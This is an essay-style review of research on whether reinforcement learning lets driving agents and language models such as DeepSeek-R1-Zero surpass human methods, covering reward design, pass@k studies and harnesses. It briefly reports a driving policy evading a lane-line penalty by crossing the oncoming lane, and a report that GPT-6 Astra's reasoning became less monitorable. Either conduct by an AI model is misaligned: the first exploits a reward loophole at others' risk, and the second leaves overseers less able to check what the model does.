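The transformer learned to turn from the correct lane, which its waypoints and its rewards for following lanes encouraged, and it failed to do so in only one of 128 test scenarios. It did not learn who has priority at a junction. In 63 scenarios, one car approached from a main road and another from a side road. The cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases, even though the other car had a yield line. Hiding that line changed the outcome in only one scenario.

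The cars had therefore solved the problem of who goes first without adopting the human priority rule. Their solution can fail with a human driver, who expects the car on the side road to wait, just as self-taught conventions in Hanabi can fail with a human partner.

The policy treated pedestrians inconsistently because the reward included nothing specific to them. It stopped for 39% of those waiting at a crossing, and when one was already walking across, it gave way in 85% of cases, usually by passing behind. At stop signs in CARLA, it often stopped only when another car was coming. The researchers had deliberately given no reward for stopping there, because most stop lines in Tartu mean "yield". Tesla's car also dropped the rule of always stopping, but because it had learned from people who break it.

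The written part of the reward also failed at red lights. It penalized the car for crossing a line across its own lane, so the transformer sometimes drove around the line through the oncoming lane. This caused about 16% of the red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected. Most of the others arose because CARLA defines a violation differently from their simulator. Gigaflow rarely ran red lights. They believe its penalty was very similar to theirs and cannot explain the difference. They suggest more precise rewards, more training, or adding human data for rules that are hard to specify.

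### Half an hour of human driving

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tested the last of these options in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. The team includes Eugene Vinitsky, one of Gigaflow's developers, but describes Gigaflow's nine reward terms as labour-intensive engineering. Their reward is +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They point out that a car trained on such a reward alone could learn to drive backwards or on the wrong side of the road. To prevent this, they trained a small network to imitate human driving, then penalised the self-play driver for straying from it, much as Diplodocus's designers had done in Diplomacy.

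They tested each driver among vehicles that replayed recorded human journeys. An at-fault collision is one that the tested driver caused.

| Training | Human driving data | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with penalty | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
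| Self-play with penalty | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| Imitation with further training | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Adding half an hour of human driving data to self-play cut the AI driver's at-fault collisions by two thirds, and it caused fewer of them than an imitation system trained on about 2,500 times as much data. But it left the road more often, so the share of journeys it completed safely hardly changed. With only ten minutes of data, that share fell. The human data seems to have taught the driver to fit in with other traffic better than self-play alone did, while self-play provided most of its skill.

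The replayed vehicles cannot react to the driver, so this test also differs from real traffic. The version with no human driving data still used maps, starting positions and destinations from recorded journeys.

Self-play may not be essential either. *DriveZero* (2026) compares training in which the network controls one car with training in which it also controls up to ten others. Other vehicles in the simulator can follow the Intelligent Driver Model, which is hand-written. The two methods performed about equally well on average, although the self-play versions had twice as many training updates. A network can apparently learn a good deal by practising among hand-written drivers, at least when they resemble the drivers in the tests.

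The simulator tells all these drivers where other vehicles are, so they avoid a large part of the problem. *Pictura* (2026) notes that few if any on-board sensors could supply the exact information that Gigaflow's agents receive. It proposes simple drawings of the road from the driver's viewpoint, which a simulator can produce quickly because they are not realistic. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also trains drivers on images, with a learner that acts and an expert that supplies the action it should have taken. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues make no claim about physical roads, and they suggest combining self-play with recorded human driving to help bridge the gap between simulation and reality.

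## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

Cornelisse and colleagues added half an hour of human driving to a system that otherwise learned on its own. A large language model starts with far more human data. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a huge collection of mostly human-written text. Many developers then apply reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the model's final answer is correct or its code passes tests. Nobody grades the steps in between.

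It is hard to tell whether language models trained by reinforcement learning abandon human methods. The reward does not require a model to use those methods, but training can only reinforce answers that the model produces, and at first those are the answers that human text has made likely. If the model ends up with an unusual method, reinforcement learning may have created it, or it may already have been in the training text.

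### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Developers usually train a model to imitate worked solutions before they begin reinforcement learning, but the DeepSeek team skipped that stage. They suspected that human reasoning patterns limit exploration, partly because written solutions often omit the checking and reconsidering that led to them. Silver and Sutton object to human data for similar reasons.

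R1-Zero's training repeated the following steps:

1. The model received a question and a short instruction to write out its reasoning before its answer. The instruction did not mention any particular way of reasoning.
2. The model wrote 16 separate responses.
3. A program gave each response a reward r for a correct answer, plus a reward for keeping to the required format.
4. The program compared each response with the others in its group by computing A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).
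5. Training made responses with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If four of the 16 responses are correct, each correct one gets an A of about 1.7 and each wrong one gets about −0.6. If only one is correct, its A is about 3.9, so a rare success has a stronger effect. If all 16 are wrong, they earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem.

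DeepSeek also penalised R1-Zero for straying from a reference model, as Diplodocus's designers had done in Diplomacy. Diplodocus's reference was always a model of human play, but DeepSeek replaced R1-Zero's reference with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps. Over 10,400 steps, the penalty therefore limited how fast R1-Zero could move away from its starting point more than how far it could move.

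R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When the model answered each question 16 times and submitted the most common answer, its accuracy reached 86.7%. Some accounts, such as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), give 71.0% instead of 77.9%. The lower figure is from before DeepSeek revised its paper.

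The model's responses also grew much longer. It increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches, and at one point in training it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step. Nobody had rewarded these habits directly. However, the base model, the version produced by pre-training, had learned from 14.8 trillion words and word fragments, including much mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues write that this material let it generate plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select and improve the best. Some of the web pages in the pre-training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. People also supplied the questions and reference answers. The "zero" in the model's name therefore describes only one stage of its training.

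### Why human examples returned

R1-Zero's output was hard to read. It sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one piece of reasoning, and it did poorly at writing and general questions. DeepSeek brought back human examples for its successor, R1, mainly to make the model more pleasant to use. The team collected correct solutions that R1-Zero had found and had people rewrite the reasoning in some of them in a conversational style. A language model then rewrote more of them in the same style, and people checked the results.

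| Test | R1-Zero | After the rewritten examples | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 79.8% |
| Chinese national mathematics olympiad | 88.1% | 58.0% | 78.8% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 75.8% | 66.1% | 71.5% |
| Recent programming problems | 50.0% | 57.5% | 65.9% |
| Following instructions | 46.6% | 71.7% | 83.3% |

The model lost much of its mathematical ability when it first learned to reason in a human style. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to the small number of examples, and further reinforcement learning restored the AIME score. R1 still scored below R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad and the science questions, but human style may not be the reason, because the later stages of R1's training also included general material such as writing. The examples improved programming performance from the start.

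R1 often writes "I" in its reasoning, while R1-Zero tended to write "we" or to avoid the first person. Guo and colleagues say that R1's vivid style mostly reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics", and they warn against taking it as a sign that the model had come to think like a person. This clearly supports the relocation view, since the human contribution moved into the training examples.

### Questions that the model writes for itself

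Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, tried to do without human questions too. Their system uses one language model in two roles, as a proposer that invents programming tasks and a solver that attempts them. Each task involves a program, an input and the output that the program produces from it. The solver sees part of this and has to supply the rest:

- In deduction, it predicts the output from the program and the input.
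- In abduction, it finds an input that makes the program produce a given output.
- In induction, it writes a program that fits examples of inputs and outputs.

Python runs the code and checks the answers. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer earns nothing for a task that the solver always or never solves. Otherwise, it earns 1 minus the fraction of attempts that succeed, so a task solved in two of eight attempts earns 0.75. The proposer learns to set problems at the edge of the solver's ability, much as an equally strong opponent does in Go.

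The system averaged 1.8 points higher on mathematics and programming tests than earlier models that had practised on human-written questions. Two models with seven billion parameters practised only on code, but their mathematics scores rose by 10.9 and 15.2 points.

Zhao and colleagues compare their system with AlphaZero, but AlphaZero's network began with random parameters, while theirs began as a pre-trained language model that could already write Python. A random network would almost never write a valid program, so it would have no tasks to practise on. People also chose the three kinds of task and the reward formula.

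The size of the gain depended on the starting model. Among models specialised in code, the gain grew from 5.7 points with three billion parameters to 13.2 with 14 billion. A model with extra pre-training on code began 3.6 points behind a general model in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead. Self-generated practice replaced human-written questions, but it worked better for models that had learned more from human text.

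### What repeated attempts reveal

Andrew Zhao, who led that project, also took part in the best-known challenge to the idea that reinforcement learning teaches language models new ways to reason. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether the base model could already solve the same problems if it had more attempts. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then on average

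pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose that a test has two problems. The base model solves the easy one 30% of the time and the hard one 1% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the easy one 90% of the time and never solves the hard one. Their average scores are:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| 8 | 51.0% | 50.0% |
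| 256 | 96.2% | 50.0% |

Yue and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning do far better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models solve more problems when both get many attempts. They found this in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In a separate training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

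A model with hundreds of attempts might reach a numerical answer by luck. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model rarely solved. On one benchmark, the base model solved 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one response contained valid reasoning. Programming answers are harder to guess, because the code has to pass every test.

They also measured how surprising the trained model's reasoning was to the base model. For a response of T words or fragments y₁, y₂, …, the perplexity is

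exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(yₜ | the problem and everything before yₜ))

where P is the base model's probability. A perplexity of 2 means that the base model was about as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing between two equally likely words. The trained model's responses had low perplexity, like the responses that the base model itself was most likely to write. This comparison covered only two AIME problems, so it is much weaker evidence than the pass@k results.

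Distillation trains a model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was allowed. In these experiments, distillation expanded what a model could do but reinforcement learning did not, which is nearly the reverse of what Silver and Sutton expect.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what the trained one can do. But what a model can already do depends on how many attempts count as reasonable, and they grant that with enough attempts, even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution. A base model that needs 1,000 attempts is also of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right. Their experiments used models of at most 32 billion parameters, and they left open whether much more training would change the result.

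### Selecting methods and adding them

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) suggests a mathematical reason why training might narrow a model's range of strategies. It treats reinforcement learning as changing how often a model uses each of a set of strategies that apply to many problems. With a penalty for straying from the base model, the idealised result has the same form as Diplodocus's policy. Rare strategies can therefore become common, but a strategy with a probability of exactly zero in the base model stays at zero.

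In a language model trained by reinforcement learning, a strategy that works on most problems displaces one that a few hard problems need. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the loss occurs on problems that the base model usually fails but would solve if it tried repeatedly.

Later experiments showed that the loss does not always occur. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models from two families on 48,000 mathematics problems. On most tests, especially in mathematics, they saw the same pattern as Yue and colleagues. But on BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved, one model's score rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with a single attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of change on a programming test.

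A larger range does not prove that the model has a new method. If the base model uses a working strategy once in 10,000 attempts, it has about a 10% chance of using it at least once in 1,024 attempts. If training makes the strategy ten times as common, that chance rises to about 64%. Cheng and colleagues prove more generally that shifting probability between existing strategies can widen or narrow a model's range for a given number of attempts.

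They also used a language model to classify the strategies in 16 responses to each of 240 questions. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training, which fits the view that training selects among strategies the base model already uses. But 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. For example, all 16 base responses to one programming problem compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's responses used binary search.

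Sixteen samples are too few to show that the base model lacked a strategy, because a strategy it uses in 2% of samples would be missing from all 16 about 72% of the time. Binary search is also standard textbook material, so the model had found a better method that people already knew.

The main reply to Yue and colleagues is that they stopped training too early. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues in which prolonged training broadened the range of solved problems. They agree with its finding that large gains tend to appear where the base model starts out weak. This finding is compatible with Yue and colleagues' results on familiar mathematics, where the base model was already stronger.

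The stage between pre-training and reinforcement learning may matter as much as the length of training. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes work by Bansal and colleagues, who applied reinforcement learning directly to models that had not finished pre-training. The models improved both when given one attempt and when given many. When the same models first imitated worked solutions, reinforcement learning tended to narrow their output. If this holds generally, training on worked examples can keep a model close to human solutions even when training on general human text does not.

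But models benefit from having some human habits before reinforcement learning begins. Qu reports that Gandhi and colleagues found that models improved more under reinforcement learning if they already checked their work, backtracked and set themselves smaller goals. Further pre-training on text rich in these habits helped models that lacked them improve.

### Combining known skills

A model could also produce something new by combining skills it already has. Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught a model individual functions, such as f and g, but withheld examples of f(g(x)). After reinforcement learning, the model could compute such combinations and transfer the ability to new settings. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found something similar in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Trained models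 solved puzzles with more numbers than the training puzzles had, and built expressions with unfamiliar structures.

Other experiments found that models need some initial ability to combine skills before reinforcement learning can extend it. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model had to solve a chain of algebra problems, carrying each result into the next. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five problems if the model had first seen chains of two, but brought no improvement if it had seen only single problems, even though it could solve each one. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both, and that accuracy stayed near zero in most settings that required a new strategy.

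Qu's explanation could reconcile these results. Reinforcement learning can reward a complete solution only if the model sometimes produces one. If a model finds the right combination of components once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 responses contains a success only about 1.6% of the time. In tests on three small language models, some versions that had mastered every component still failed to improve because they never produced a complete solution. A modest number of examples of the combination was enough for them to start improving.

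The five-move line raised the same difficulty, and human examples help here for the same reason. Again, they need not supply the final method. In Qu's account, they make success frequent enough for the model to then learn through practice.

Dharna and colleagues argue from cases such as AlphaGo that reward-driven systems can create new knowledge instead of only interpolating between their training examples. However, AlphaGo is a poor guide to these language-model experiments, because even random play in Go produces a winner, while a language model that fails every attempt at a problem has no successful attempt to compare with the failures.

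### The language of reasoning

If training rewards only the final answer, it reinforces whatever text tends to come before correct answers, whether or not a person can follow that text. A model's reasoning might therefore drift from ordinary language, just as agents that invent their own signals won't necessarily end up using English.

R1-Zero gives some evidence of drift. Its mixture of languages probably came from pre-training on both Chinese and English text, according to Guo and colleagues, but nothing in its reward discouraged the mixing. For R1, they added a reward equal to

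(number of words in the target language) / (number of words)

and found that this slightly reduced performance. Readable reasoning seems to have had a small cost. Still, a text that switches between English and Chinese is in two human languages, and someone who knows both can read it.

Pre-training, however, gives a model the habits of human writing, and ordinary reinforcement learning changes them only where a change earns more reward. The low perplexity that Yue and colleagues measured suggests that their trained model still reasoned in text that the base model was likely to produce. Their model was small, though, and longer training gives a model more opportunity to drift from those habits.

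Developers can also put pressure on how a model reasons. DeepSeek filtered out reasoning that mixed languages when it prepared the training examples for R1, and later in training it checked the model's reasoning as well as its answers for safety. Guo and colleagues suspected that R1-Zero's raw reasoning had potential beyond "the limitations of current human priors", but they chose to make the reasoning readable in the model that people would use.

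In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its newest flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become less monitorable, meaning that people can learn less from it about what the model is doing. This could happen without a new language if the model writes down less of its reasoning.

### Mathematics

Mathematics offers a stricter test of whether models go beyond human methods, since a correct proof of an open problem is new by definition, though it may use only familiar techniques. *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, by the mathematician Asvin G., describes two kinds of concept that help to distinguish such proofs from those that use new methods. An implicit concept changes which of the available steps a solver tries first, while an explicit concept adds a new kind of step.

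The essay illustrates the difference with the problem of whether dominoes can exactly cover a chessboard that has lost two diagonally opposite corners. Someone who tries one arrangement after another learns almost nothing from each failure. But each domino covers one square of each colour. The missing corners are the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain, and no arrangement can cover them all. Colour plays no part in the rules for placing dominoes, so the solver has to introduce it.

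In these terms, AlphaGo's policy is a collection of implicit concepts, because it ranks legal moves without adding new ones. Asvin G. places language models in the same group. They have strong prior knowledge and can search through written reasoning, but Asvin G. concludes that they still cannot create new concepts while working on a problem.

This conclusion may be too strong. Although a language model's parameters stay fixed while it reasons, it can write down a new definition and then use it, as a mathematician does on paper. It is harder to establish that the definition is new. A model that solves a chessboard problem by colouring the squares has probably read the solution, so a conclusive test would need a problem whose key concept is missing from the literature.

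The essay also predates OpenAI's solutions to open problems, which Zvi reported in October 2026. Solving dozens of them would be a great achievement but would not by itself show that the model had invented concepts. AlphaGo became superhuman with implicit concepts alone, and a model that knows the techniques of every field may solve a problem by applying one that specialists had not thought to use there. It is similarly unclear whether AlphaEvolve invented concepts to find its matrix methods.

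A proof checker such as Lean can confirm that each step of a proof follows from the last, but not that the ideas are new. Specialists have to judge that by comparing the proof with what their field already knew. Zvi's newsletter credits both Claude and Levent Alpoge with the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Even if the proof is correct, the shared credit does not establish which of them supplied the decisive idea. The correctness of that proof and the novelty of the techniques in the wider set of solutions are both still unconfirmed.

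Training these systems this way also favours some kinds of mathematics over others. DeepSeek left proofs out of its 26,000 mathematics questions because it could not mark them reliably, so its models trained on problems with a final answer. AlphaProof avoided this restriction by writing proofs in a form that a program could check. Neither method would reward a concept that makes a subject clearer without producing a checkable result.

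### Scaffolds and the ARC tests

People often run a language model inside a scaffold, or harness, which is code that manages its instructions, memory, tools or search. This code can contain human knowledge that is no longer part of the model's training.

Li and colleagues tested agents on games with hidden rules, running the same model in several harnesses. Some harnesses followed a preset procedure for learning from experience, such as writing lessons after each attempt. OpenCode, a general programming tool, let the model decide when to review earlier results, run a calculation or check a plan. The average best score with Claude Opus 5 was 74.5 in OpenCode and 66.1 with the best preset procedure, and with Kimi K3 it was 68.5 and 63.3. These results favour Sutton's advice to build in general tools and leave the method to the learner, although people still designed the tools.

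Two tests from the ARC Prize Foundation give less clear evidence. One is ARC-AGI-2, the set of puzzles that AlexNot attempted with hand-written pattern-matchers. On 3 February 2026, a hand-built system led with 72.9%. Days later, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6%. Sutton would expect a specially designed system to lose its lead to a stronger general model, as happened here. But the two results do not isolate the effect of the hand-built part, because Gemini may run search procedures that outsiders cannot see, and the newer model might have scored even higher with a similar scaffold around it.

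In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how agents deal with unfamiliar interactive environments. The model scored 62.7% with a standard harness (the code around the model) and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. The harness accounted for this 37-point gap, which strongly supports the relocation view. However, OpenAI's features manage information and do not encode a strategy for each game, so Sutton could fairly count them among the general methods he recommends.
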